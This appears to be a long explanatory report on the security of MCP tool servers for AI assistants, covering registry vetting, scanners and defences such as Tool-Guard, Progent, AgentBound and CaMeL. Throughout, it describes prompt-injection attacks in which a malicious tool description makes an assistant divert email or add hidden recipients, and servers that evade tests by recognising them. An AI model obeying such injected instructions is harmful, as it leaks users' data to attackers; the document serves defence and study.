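If a malicious server can recognize which calls are tests, it can answer those correctly and alter the rest. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a fixed set of tests. When an impostor could recognize the tests in the set, ProbeID couldn't distinguish the impostor from the genuine tool, however many tests it ran.

Secret random tests are harder to evade. Suppose the converter chooses in advance to answer correctly on a share ρ of the possible test inputs. The chance that at least one of m random tests receives a wrong answer is:

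P(wrong answer) = 1 − ρᵐ

If the converter is correct on 90% of inputs, 16 tests have about an 81% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The client's threshold then determines whether it refuses the tool.

The tests become less secret with use. In the 16-task experiment, the check with up to 512 tests used a tool's whole collection every time, so a server that logged its calls could have learned the list. A server might also notice hundreds of unusual calls arriving at once. The researchers' guarantee doesn't cover a server that observes the tests and adapts to them. Spreading the tests among the user's ordinary calls might make them harder to spot, but it would also delay detection.

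The reference can also be wrong. If the converter gives false results from its fiftieth call onward, most of the 512 saved answers will already be false, and ProbeID will treat them as correct.

Testing also makes real calls to the tool. The converter can answer 512 calls with little risk, but the mail server might send 512 emails. Chen and colleagues therefore limit testing to tools that only read data or to a sandbox, a separate environment where the calls do no harm. Even there, ProbeID would miss a server like `postmark-mcp`, whose response stayed the same while it secretly copied each email. Remote tools can also take a long time to test. A full check of one weather tool took about four minutes.

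### Tying a call to the version the model read

A tool that passes these checks may still change after the model decides to call it and before the call runs, as Kim and Kang showed with the `private` argument of GitHub's server. Their defence, formation-consistent dispatch, records which version of the tool the model had read.

1. A gateway gives the client each tool definition with a signed credential that identifies the version and settings of the server behind it.
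2. The client stores the credential and shows the model only the definition.
3. When the model produces a call, the client attaches the credential for the definition that the model read, even if the client has since received a newer one.
4. The gateway sends the call to that exact version. If that version is no longer available, the gateway refuses the call unless the client's record already names an approved replacement.
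5. A final check beside the tool confirms the version and settings before anything happens.

The gateway can approve a replacement for one call and not another. Kim and Kang assess each call with software that analyses the server's source code to work out what the call would do. An expert must first write a profile of which parts of the code matter. The replacement must already be on record when the model makes the call, so the gateway can't choose a convenient version later.

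The researchers tested this with six calls that a model had made under GitHub's version 1.4.0. They retired that version, leaving only version 1.3.0. Three calls explicitly requested a private repository, and three relied on the newer version making repositories private by default.

| Rule | Calls that set `private` to true | Calls that omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | All 3 stopped | All 3 stopped |
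| Run on the older version | All 3 requested private repositories | All 3 requested public repositories |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | All 3 requested private repositories | All 3 stopped |

Unlike simply refusing the older version, this approach lets safe calls continue without a new approval. Stopped calls must go back to the model, which can then read the older version's definition.

The source-code analysis worked on 29 of 32 official releases of four servers without changes to the profiles. The other three, all DBHub releases, needed human review because the relevant code had moved. Kim and Kang chose the releases to study particular changes, so this isn't a success rate for MCP servers in general. Each profile covers only one part of one server, so extending the method to thousands of publishers would take a lot of work.

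On a single machine, the added checks took less than a millisecond. Across three cloud machines, they added a median of about 10 milliseconds when calls ran one at a time. With 32 calls running at once, the system handled 62.7% as many requests per second as it did without protection.

Formation-consistent dispatch suits a company that runs its own servers behind a gateway. It would stop someone who controls the company's network routing from sending an approved call to an older release. But it assumes that whoever registers a version describes it truthfully. The operator of a remote converter could register one version and run another. Kim and Kang suggest strengthening the evidence with remote attestation, in which a machine supplies signed proof of the software it is running. The converter's operator would have to agree to provide that proof, and someone would still have to examine the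 software.

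## What can vetting before and after listing catch?

Few users can examine a server's software themselves, so most rely on whoever listed it. A user might find the unit converter in the official MCP registry or in the directories that Anthropic and OpenAI run for their own assistants. It could also appear in the registry that Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced for AI agents on Windows computers. The rules differ widely:

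| | Identity check | Test before listing | When a tool changes | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | None of the server's code | No check, since the registry holds no tool definitions | Maintainers take the record down by hand |
| Anthropic's directory | A paid account and company details | Automatic scan; a trial of each tool for some connectors | The change goes live without resubmission | Anthropic can delist at any time |
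| OpenAI's directory | Verified person or business, and control of the domain | Automatic scan and review with eight test cases | The old definition stays until the new one passes an automatic check | OpenAI can restrict or remove at any time |
| Windows registry | Signed package | Package format and declared permissions | The publisher must declare the new tool list in the package | Microsoft can revoke the signature and block the software |

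The official registry and the Windows rules are both still previews and may change.

### Who is behind the listing?

The official Model Context Protocol registry ties a server's name to a domain or GitHub account its publisher controls. A mail provider that owns `examplemail.com` can publish under names beginning with `com.examplemail/` after adding a record to its domain settings or a file to its website. A developer without a domain can use a GitHub account, and the server's name then begins with `io.github.` followed by the account name. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name, because otherwise any member could overwrite its servers.

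These rules stop the converter's publisher from using the mail provider's prefix. But publishers choose the rest of the name, so `io.github.unitfan/examplemail` might still look official to someone who doesn't know which prefix to expect.

OpenAI calls its directory entries plugins. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* requires every publisher to verify their identity as a person or a business. *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires them to place a code on the server's domain to prove that they control it. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forb ​id adding "MCP" or "MCP Server" to a company or product name, the habit that makes affix-squatting easy. OpenAI also rejects plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service. That rule would have excluded the copy of Postmark's server, but its developer published it on npm.

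Anthropic's directory policy makes developers responsible for verifying that they own or control the addresses their software connects to, but Anthropic doesn't require proof of domain ownership. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a connector, except on company plans, where only certain people can.

On Windows, the publisher's signature identifies the package. Microsoft requires a certificate from its Trusted Root Program for production releases, according to *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*.

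All these checks can fail if an attacker takes over a genuine publisher's account. A stricter identity check on Postman, for example, would not have stopped the infected versions of its server.

### What do reviewers test?

Anthropic and OpenAI both ban shadowing by description, though neither uses the term. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools, contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. OpenAI bans text that manipulates how the model chooses or uses other plugins. It also bans disparaging alternatives, so a tool called `email_sender_v2` couldn't claim that the original is out of date. The addition tool that redirected email in Invariant's experiment would have broken both companies' rules.

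Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with the label "Community". It may then choose connectors that seem highly useful and review them more closely, with a person trying every tool. Connectors that pass get a checkmark and the label "Verified". An obscure unit converter would probably remain a Community connector, because Anthropic selects for usefulness rather than risk. Even for Verified connectors, Anthropic warns that its review "isn't a security audit".

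For a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI requires five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act. The publisher writes all eight and records a video of the plugin handling them. If the plugin needs a sign-in, the publisher also gives the reviewers a test account.

These tests can show that a plugin does its job, but a malicious server could recognise the reviewers' test account, or behave well until the review ends.

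Microsoft's preview appears to vet servers less strictly than the company had planned. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced in May that servers would have to undergo security testing before appearing in the Windows registry. The criteria Microsoft published with the November preview covered signing, declared permissions and confinement, but didn't mention security testing.

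The official MCP Registry leaves scanning server code to others. Its moderation policy describes the registry as "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

### What do automatic scanners look for?

Wang and colleagues' *MCPGuard* mainly surveys attacks and other researchers' defences, despite its title. It describes scanners that work in several ways.

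The simplest checks, like Kraishan's, search descriptions and code for known patterns, such as a function that runs whatever text it receives as a command. These searches are fast, but an attacker can evade them by rewording an instruction, and legitimate code can contain the same functions. Just over half of the findings Kraishan checked by hand were real.

Other scanners use AI models to analyze the meaning of text. The similarly named MCP-Guard combines both approaches. It first filters out obvious attacks by their patterns, then passes the remaining text to a neural network trained on attacks against MCP. For uncertain cases, it also uses a language model and combines the two models' results.

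McpSafetyScanner tests a server by using it. One AI agent plays a hacker and tries the server's tools, another looks up related threats, and a third writes the report. This can reveal flaws that aren't apparent from the description, but only if the agents happen to trigger them.

All of these scanners examine the server as it is on the day of the scan, so they can't find code or instructions that the publisher adds later. A directory that displays a clean result as a permanent badge may therefore mislead users.

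### How often do descriptions disagree with the code?

Reviewers who read only a tool's description must assume that it is accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tested that assumption on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Their software, DCIChecker, examined each tool in four steps:

1. It extracted the tool's name, input schema and description, and collected the code behind them, including any helper functions.
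2. It asked a language model whether the description and the code agreed.
3. In a separate prompt, it asked the model to look for disagreements.
4. If the two answers conflicted, the model compared the reasons for each and made a final decision.

The researchers used two opposite questions because language models tend to go along with a question's framing. A model asked to confirm that a description is accurate may overlook a problem, while one asked to find problems may invent them.

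They counted a tool as inconsistent if:

F_claimed ≠ F_actual, or E_actual ⊈ E_claimed

F is what the tool does for the user, and E is the set of its side effects. The first condition catches any mismatch in function, and the second catches any side effect that the description leaves out.

DCIChecker flagged 9.93% of the tools, or about 1,900, most of them from a small share of the servers. The figure depends on a language model's judgement, and a flagged tool isn't necessarily malicious, because descriptions also become inaccurate when developers update the code and forget the text. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the code could do.

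That matters for reviewers, because trying a tool can expose an exaggerated promise but often can't expose a hidden side effect. The researchers' categories would look like this for the converter:

| Problem | Example | Would a few test calls reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | The description promises currencies, but the code handles only length and weight | Yes, if the reviewer tries a currency |
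| Different function | The tool deletes a file instead of converting a quantity | Usually, because no conversion comes back |
| Undeclared function | The tool also searches the user's cloud storage | Only if the extra results appear in the answer |
| Vague description | "Processes quantities" | The description itself shows the problem |
| Heavy use of resources | The tool first indexes the whole disk | Only if the reviewer monitors the computer |
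| Undeclared change | The tool alters the permissions on a folder | No, the answer looks normal |
| Undeclared data transfer | The tool sends each request to an analytics service | No, the answer looks normal |

The last three require reading the code or monitoring the machine, and a directory that sees only a remote server's responses can do neither. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries check descriptions against code before listing a server, but a publisher could show the registry one version of the code and run another.

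The researchers also describe a side effect that could be innocent. A weather tool saves the cities a user asks about and reports each query to an analytics service, perhaps to improve later recommendations. The user may still object, and a reviewer would have to decide whether this is an attack or the tool's description is just incomplete.

### What happens when a listed tool changes?

Suppose the converter has passed every review, and its publisher now adds an instruction to its description to copy a stranger on every email.

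Publishers in Anthropic's directory change a description by deploying the new one to the server. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that this required no resubmission and that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version keeps the first statement but omits the second. Anthropic's directory policy refers to "initial and ongoing reviews", while the directory terms allow Anthropic to test a connector at any time but do not oblige it to monitor one.

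The rules are stricter for the public listing than for the tools. If the publisher edits the converter's description in the directory, Anthropic holds the edit until a reviewer approves it. But the publisher doesn't need that approval to change the tool description that Claude reads.

OpenAI, by contrast, scans each published server daily and compares its tools with the stored definitions. If a tool's description or schema has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes automatic checks. New tools stay unavailable until they pass too, and deleted tools disappear as soon as a scan detects the deletion.

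ChatGPT gives the model only descriptions that OpenAI has checked. This avoids the problem with Alfred and Bob's daily scan, where a new description could influence the model for hours before the scanner found it. The interval between scans delays legitimate updates instead of exposing users to malicious ones. A server also gains little by showing the scanner a harmless description, because the model will read that same description.

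The arrangement is new. OpenAI previously held changed definitions until it had reviewed a new version, and a developer in the thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* reported waiting about two weeks. Automatic checks are faster. A publisher whose update fails can read the reason, change the wording and request another scan, which helps honest developers correct mistakes but could also give attackers more chances to find wording that passes.

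PromptArmor, a security company, counted between 49 and 221 rewritten tool descriptions a week across Claude and ChatGPT connectors in May and June 2026. The average was about 140 a week, or 28 per working day across both directories. A small team could review that many by hand, although the number of ChatGPT connectors nearly doubled over the same period, from 1,014 to 1,933.

Windows compares the tool list that a publisher declares in the package with the one the server returns when it runs. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* requires the two lists to match exactly and forbids servers from changing their tools, descriptions or schemas while running. A packaged server that rewrote its definitions after three calls, as the Deadbugz server did, would therefore fail the check. But the publisher could declare the malicious description in a new package, and the lists would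 match again.

None of these checks covers new code on a remote server. OpenAI states that changes affecting only the server take effect immediately, without a scan or a new submission. However, a publisher can't secretly move to a different host, because OpenAI requires a new plugin submission for that.

### Alexa had the same gap

Before listing skills, the add-ons for its Alexa voice assistant, Amazon certified that they followed its rules. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested this process for *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020) by submitting 234 skills that deliberately broke the rules, and Amazon certified all of them.

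A year later, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues showed in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021) that a developer could change a skill's code after certification to make it ask users for private information. The code usually ran on a server the developer controlled, and Amazon required a new certification if the developer changed the phrases the skill responded to, but not if only the code changed. The researchers also found that a developer could publish under another company's name.

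Amazon responded that it reviewed new skills, monitored live ones, and quickly deactivated any it found to be malicious. Monitoring can shorten an attack, but it doesn't stop a developer from changing the code.

The comparison holds best for remote MCP servers. OpenAI's directory also checks a definition but leaves the publisher able to replace the code behind it. Its identity and domain checks do address the false company names. In other ways MCP is riskier. A skill had to ask aloud for a phone number, and the user could refuse. A mail server already receives the text of each email and can copy it without asking. A skill also couldn't normally change how Alexa used other skills, whereas a converter's description can redirect a message sent through the mail server.

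### Does removal reach people who are already connected?

Someone has to discover a malicious server before anyone can remove it. OpenAI investigates reports from users. The official Model Context Protocol registry's instructions are to report a malicious server to the site that hosts its package, such as npm, and then to the registry's maintainers on GitHub. Neither route helps much if users can't see the harm, as happened with `postmark-mcp`.

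Removing a server from a list stops new users from finding it there, but doesn't necessarily stop existing users from running it. Deleting a record from the official registry leaves installed copies in place. Similarly, anyone who knows a connector's address can add it as a custom connector even if Anthropic's directory doesn't list it.

Windows can go further with local servers. Microsoft requires signed code partly so it can revoke a signature later, and its November announcement describes blocking malicious software through certificate checks and antivirus tools. This could stop a program already on someone's computer. Blocking a remote converter would cut off the connection, but the operator would keep any data already collected.

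### What does vetting cost, and whom does it help?

Vetting makes some attacks harder. An attacker who wants a plugin in OpenAI's directory needs a verified identity, a domain and a working product. If OpenAI removes the plugin, the attacker must obtain at least some of these again. Harmed users can also pursue a named publisher, if the identity is genuine. A named publisher is more useful than a GitHub star count, which Kraishan found had almost no relation to a server's security findings.

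But an attacker willing to wait may find a listing worthwhile, because it brings users who trust the directory and the harmful change can come later. Most participants in Song and colleagues' study said that signs such as a verified icon could increase their trust. Claude may also suggest any connector in the directory during a conversation. A Community converter that had passed only an automatic scan could therefore reach users who never searched for it, although Claude would remind them before they connected that Anthropic hadn't reviewed it in depth.

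Vetting also burdens honest publishers. The developer of a free unit converter would need eight test cases, a video and public web pages for the product, support, privacy policy and terms of service to list it in OpenAI's directory. Windows would require a signing certificate. A large mail provider probably has most of this already, while a hobbyist might decide it isn't worth the effort. The ban on unofficial connectors also excludes independent developers who build a useful server for a company that offers none.

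If those developers leave the directories, some of their users may add the servers by address instead, with no review. Anthropic's two labels are one compromise that lets small publishers get listed after an automatic scan while a few connectors receive closer attention. The compromise would protect users better if Anthropic also considered how much harm a connector could do when choosing which ones to review more closely. A little-used server that can send email or read files may deserve a human reviewer more than a popular one that reports the weather.

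## What limits the harm once a malicious tool is connected?

A converter whose publisher meant harm from the start can still have a valid signature, an unchanged definition and a directory listing. Other measures can limit the damage even if nobody recognises the converter as malicious.

The email diversion has five steps. The client loads both servers' definitions (1), the user asks for an email to Dana (2), the model enters the attacker's address (3), the client forwards the call (4), and the mail server sends the message (5). Each measure acts at a different point:

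| Measure | Where it interrupts the diversion |
|---|---|
| Use the converter and the mail server in separate sessions | Step 1: the model never reads both definitions together |
| Plan from the user's request alone | Step 3: the planner hasn't read the converter's description |
| Hide the converter's text while the model writes the email | Step 3, on a second attempt |
| Show the call's arguments to the user | Between steps 3 and 4 |
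| Allow emails only to known addresses | Step 4: the client refuses to forward the call |
| Confine the converter's code | Nowhere, because the code plays no part |

### Keeping servers apart

The simplest measure is to connect fewer servers. In tests on models from 2024, Maloyan and Namiot put one server under an attacker's control and varied how many were connected. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two and 78.3% with five. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, attributes a 78.3% success rate with five servers to the security team Unit 42. The matching figures suggest that both sources report the same measurement.

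Someone who needs both the mail server and the converter can use them in separate sessions. They would then have to copy the distance in kilometres across by hand to email it to Dana. The separation fails if the assistant remembers things between sessions. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an assistant that saves an invoice on Monday with an attacker's bank account in it and pays it on Tuesday.

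A client could instead keep both servers in one session and restrict the data that passes between them. Maloyan and Namiot found that asking the user about each transfer reduced task completion from 94.2% to 87.4%, much less than a complete ban did. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. But such rules may not stop the email diversion, because the assistant never calls the converter and so receives no data from it.

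In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) address that case with Tool-Guard, a defence that separates the tools' descriptions. Tool-Guard would handle the email to Dana as follows.

1. The model reads all the definitions and proposes a call to `send_email` with the attacker's address.
2. Before the call runs, a language model checks whether it fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from that request or from earlier results. This check doesn't include any tool descriptions.
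3. The attacker's address has no such source, so Tool-Guard blocks the call and moves `send_email` to a separate list.
4. The main model plans again, once with only the separate list in view and once with only the other tools. When it sees `send_email` without the converter's description, nothing tells it to use any address but Dana's.

The researchers tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of the tools. With Tool-Guard, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of tests on average with GPT-4o and 0.8% with GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers used software to keep rewording the descriptions, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 15.5% without the defence and 2.1% with it.

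The check in step 2 provided most of this protection. With the check alone, the attack success rate was the same, but the assistant completed 55.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72.2% under the full design. Separating the descriptions therefore mainly helps the assistant finish its work after the check blocks a call.

With Tool-Guard, tasks took about 3.7 times as long overall, and an average banking task took 14.8 seconds instead of 4.0. The check also accepts values from earlier results, so a converter that the assistant had already called might be able to plant an address that looks legitimate. The attacks in these tests mostly added an unwanted call to a trusted tool, whereas the email diversion changes a call that the user requested.

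### Rules on what a call may contain

A client can also refuse any email to an unknown address. The user's rule might list the permitted values for each field:

```json
{
  "send_email": {
    "to":  ["dana@example.com", "lee@example.com"],
    "cc":  [],
    "bcc": []
  }
}
```

The empty lists matter because, as Shen and colleagues warn, a malicious description can make the assistant add a hidden recipient in the `bcc` field, which a rule that checks only `to` would miss. A rule that allows every address at a public email service isn't much better, because the attacker can open an account there.

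The check is ordinary code, so a persuasive description can't change its decision. The drawback is that the user has to extend the list before writing to someone new. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that strict permissions can block legitimate variations in a call, and that permissions on individual calls can't detect sensitive content sent to an authorised destination. If Dana's own account were compromised, the rule would let everything through.

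Writing such rules for every tool and task would be tedious. Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the task proceeds. Ordinary software then compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any revision that would allow a new call needs approval. Only 6% of revisions in the AgentDojo tests did.

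With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The assistant completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, every expansion of the rules was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

Those attacks hid instructions in data, such as the text of an email. Progent treats the list of tools as trusted, and the model that drafts the rules reads it, so the converter's description could lead that model to permit the attacker's address. Shi, Wang and colleagues tested this with poisoned descriptions aimed at Progent's rule-writing step, and attacks still succeeded relatively often. Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely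 resembled those of genuine ones, so shadowing by name remains a problem too.

A fixed list of recipients written by the user avoids the first weakness. Progent supports such rules and gives them priority over the generated ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cautions that the guarantees then depend on people writing correct and complete rules, which is error-prone. Forgetting the `bcc` field would be a typical mistake.

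Progent adds less delay than Tool-Guard but uses more computation. In the Tool-Guard researchers' comparison, an assistant with Progent took about 1.2 times as long as an unprotected one and used 3.7 times as many tokens on ordinary tasks.

### Confining the server's code

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the server itself can do. Each server comes with a list of the permissions it needs, much like an Android app. The user fills in the details, such as which folder the server may read, and the server runs in a container that blocks everything else. A simple converter would need no access to files or the network, while one that fetches exchange rates would need access to a single web address.

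Most servers need more than that. Of 296 popular servers, 83.1% needed to connect to the network and 74.1% needed to read files. The researchers generated the permission lists automatically and asked the developers of 96 servers to check them. Most didn't reply, but 17 of the 21 who gave a verdict accepted the list as correct.

In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that tried to use files, commands or addresses outside the server's permissions. One was a rug pull in which a weather tool changed its description after the third call to make the assistant read a settings file and retrieve access keys.

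AgentBound couldn't stop shadowing by description. In Song and colleagues' cryptocurrency example, the redirected transfer stayed within the permissions of the trusted server that made it. The email diversion would also succeed, because the mail server is allowed to send email. AgentBound would probably also have missed the hidden recipient in `postmark-mcp`, because the copies left through the mail service that the server needed anyway.

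The container added little delay, up to about 0.4 seconds when starting a server and less than a millisecond per operation. Setting permissions is a larger burden, because a user who works in a different folder each time must approve each one. The container also can't confine a remote server.

Even for a local server, AgentBound doesn't restrict the network until after it installs the package. A connection like the one `mcp-runcommand-server` opened during installation could therefore still have started, although only from inside the container.

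### Making the plan first

An ordinary assistant decides its next step after reading the result of the last one, which gives a malicious result the chance to redirect it. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different design in 2025, called CaMeL. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a short program before any tool runs. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted results. For the request to convert 12 miles and email the answer, the program might be:

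```python
answer = convert_units(12, "mile", "kilometre")
send_email(to="dana@example.com", body=answer)
```

If the converter returns an instruction to email someone else, the program doesn't change, and the instruction becomes part of the message to Dana. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that malicious text can still affect the inputs to the planned calls. For example, the converter could return a false figure. So CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks it against rules for each tool.

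This protects against the converter's results, but its description could still cause harm. A planner normally needs the tool definitions to know which tools exist. If it reads the converter's description along with the others, that description could lead it to write the attacker's address into the program, which would then run as planned. Girrens and Wang describe a later design, ACE, as extending CaMeL's separation to tool descriptions, which implies that CaMeL's planner lacks this protection.

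Trust labels may not limit the harm when the planner copies a value from a malicious tool description. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, labels each value by how far it can be trusted, and it gives values that the planner writes into the program the same label as the user's request. An address copied from a malicious description would therefore get the same label as one the user supplied.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by hiding the installed tools from the planner. The planner sees only the user's request and describes the tools the task needs, such as one that sends an email to a given address. A separate step then looks for installed tools that match, comparing each one independently so that one tool's description can't affect how another is assessed. The converter's text about email addresses never reaches the model that writes the plan.

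ACE could still choose an impostor in the matching step. If two tools fit equally well, ACE selects the one with fewer declared privileges, and each tool's developer writes that declaration. The converter's publisher could offer a copy of `send_email` and declare fewer privileges for it than the real one has.

Hiding the descriptions can also make the assistant much less useful. Girrens and Wang tested SPA both ways on AgentDojo, with and without enforcing the trust labels:

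| Planner sees tool descriptions | Trust labels enforced | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| No | No | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| No | Yes | 6.7% | 0.0% |

With descriptions hidden, about three-quarters of the runs failed because the software couldn't match the invented tools to real ones. The trust labels caused a different failure. If the user asks the assistant to write to the address in Lee's latest message, the system may refuse to use that address as a recipient because it comes from an untrusted email.

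These results come from a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. ACE completed 75.2% of tasks on a different benchmark with its best combination of models, so better matching may recover much of the loss. The attacks in SPA's tests were in tool results, so the table shows how much hiding descriptions reduces performance, but not how well it protects against poisoned ones. Li and colleagues did test one malicious description, a taxi app's instruction to the planner to leave out a competitor, and ACE prevented the attack.

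Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some useful requests. An assistant can't plan how to "do what Alice's email asks" until it has read the email. Progent handles such tasks by allowing new calls with approval, but this gives an attacker a chance to get a harmful call approved.

### Showing the user what will be sent

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to prevent data leaks. This is well suited to the email diversion because the tool's name looks right and the user did ask for an email, so the only visible sign of the attack is the recipient's address.

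The user of Cursor in Invariant's email test had no such chance, because the dialog hid part of the arguments. A better dialog would put the recipient first and compare it with the request:

```text
Send email from your account
To:      relay@example.net   NOT IN YOUR CONTACTS
Cc, Bcc: none
Request: "Email Dana about lunch"
```

The dialog would also need to show the whole message, so that a long run of spaces can't push text out of view as one did in the WhatsApp test. To build this dialog, a client needs the call itself, access to the user's contacts, and knowledge of which of the tool's arguments holds the recipient.

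Confirmation prompts interrupt the user's work, and people stop reading them when they appear too often. Adding a recipient rule would reduce the interruptions, since the client could send messages to known addresses without a prompt and ask only about new ones. But no prompt can show a recipient that the mail server adds after receiving the call, or reveal that the converter returned the wrong figure.

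### Cleaning up afterwards

The specification also recommends logging tool use. As with Deadbugz, the calls alone wouldn't explain a diversion, so the log should also include the definition of every tool the model could see, even those it didn't call. To save space, the client can store each definition once and record only its fingerprint with every call. The log will contain private messages, however, so it needs protection too.

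Removing the converter stops new diversions, but the user may have to remove it from several applications and devices. A company that routes all its connections through a gateway can block the server for everyone there, but this won't block copies that staff have installed locally. Users should also start new conversations, since old ones may retain traces of a removed server.

The next step is to revoke credentials, such as the access tokens that let a server act on an account. Which credentials matter depends on the attack. In the email diversion, the user should replace any passwords or keys that the diverted emails contained. Cancelling the converter's token achieves little, because the converter never had access to the mail account. If the mail server was malicious, the user needs to cancel its access with the mail provider, because deleting the server from the client may leave its token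 valid.

Dhamsania recommends tokens that expire quickly and permit only what the task requires, such as reading a mailbox without full access to it. Servers should also fetch a token for each call instead of keeping one in memory from startup, where nobody can effectively revoke it. Users can end up signing in more often if the client can't renew short-lived tokens automatically, and revoking a shared key interrupts every other program that uses it.

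None of this recovers an email that has already gone out. The attacker keeps the copy, so the user may need to warn Dana and anyone else whose information was in it.
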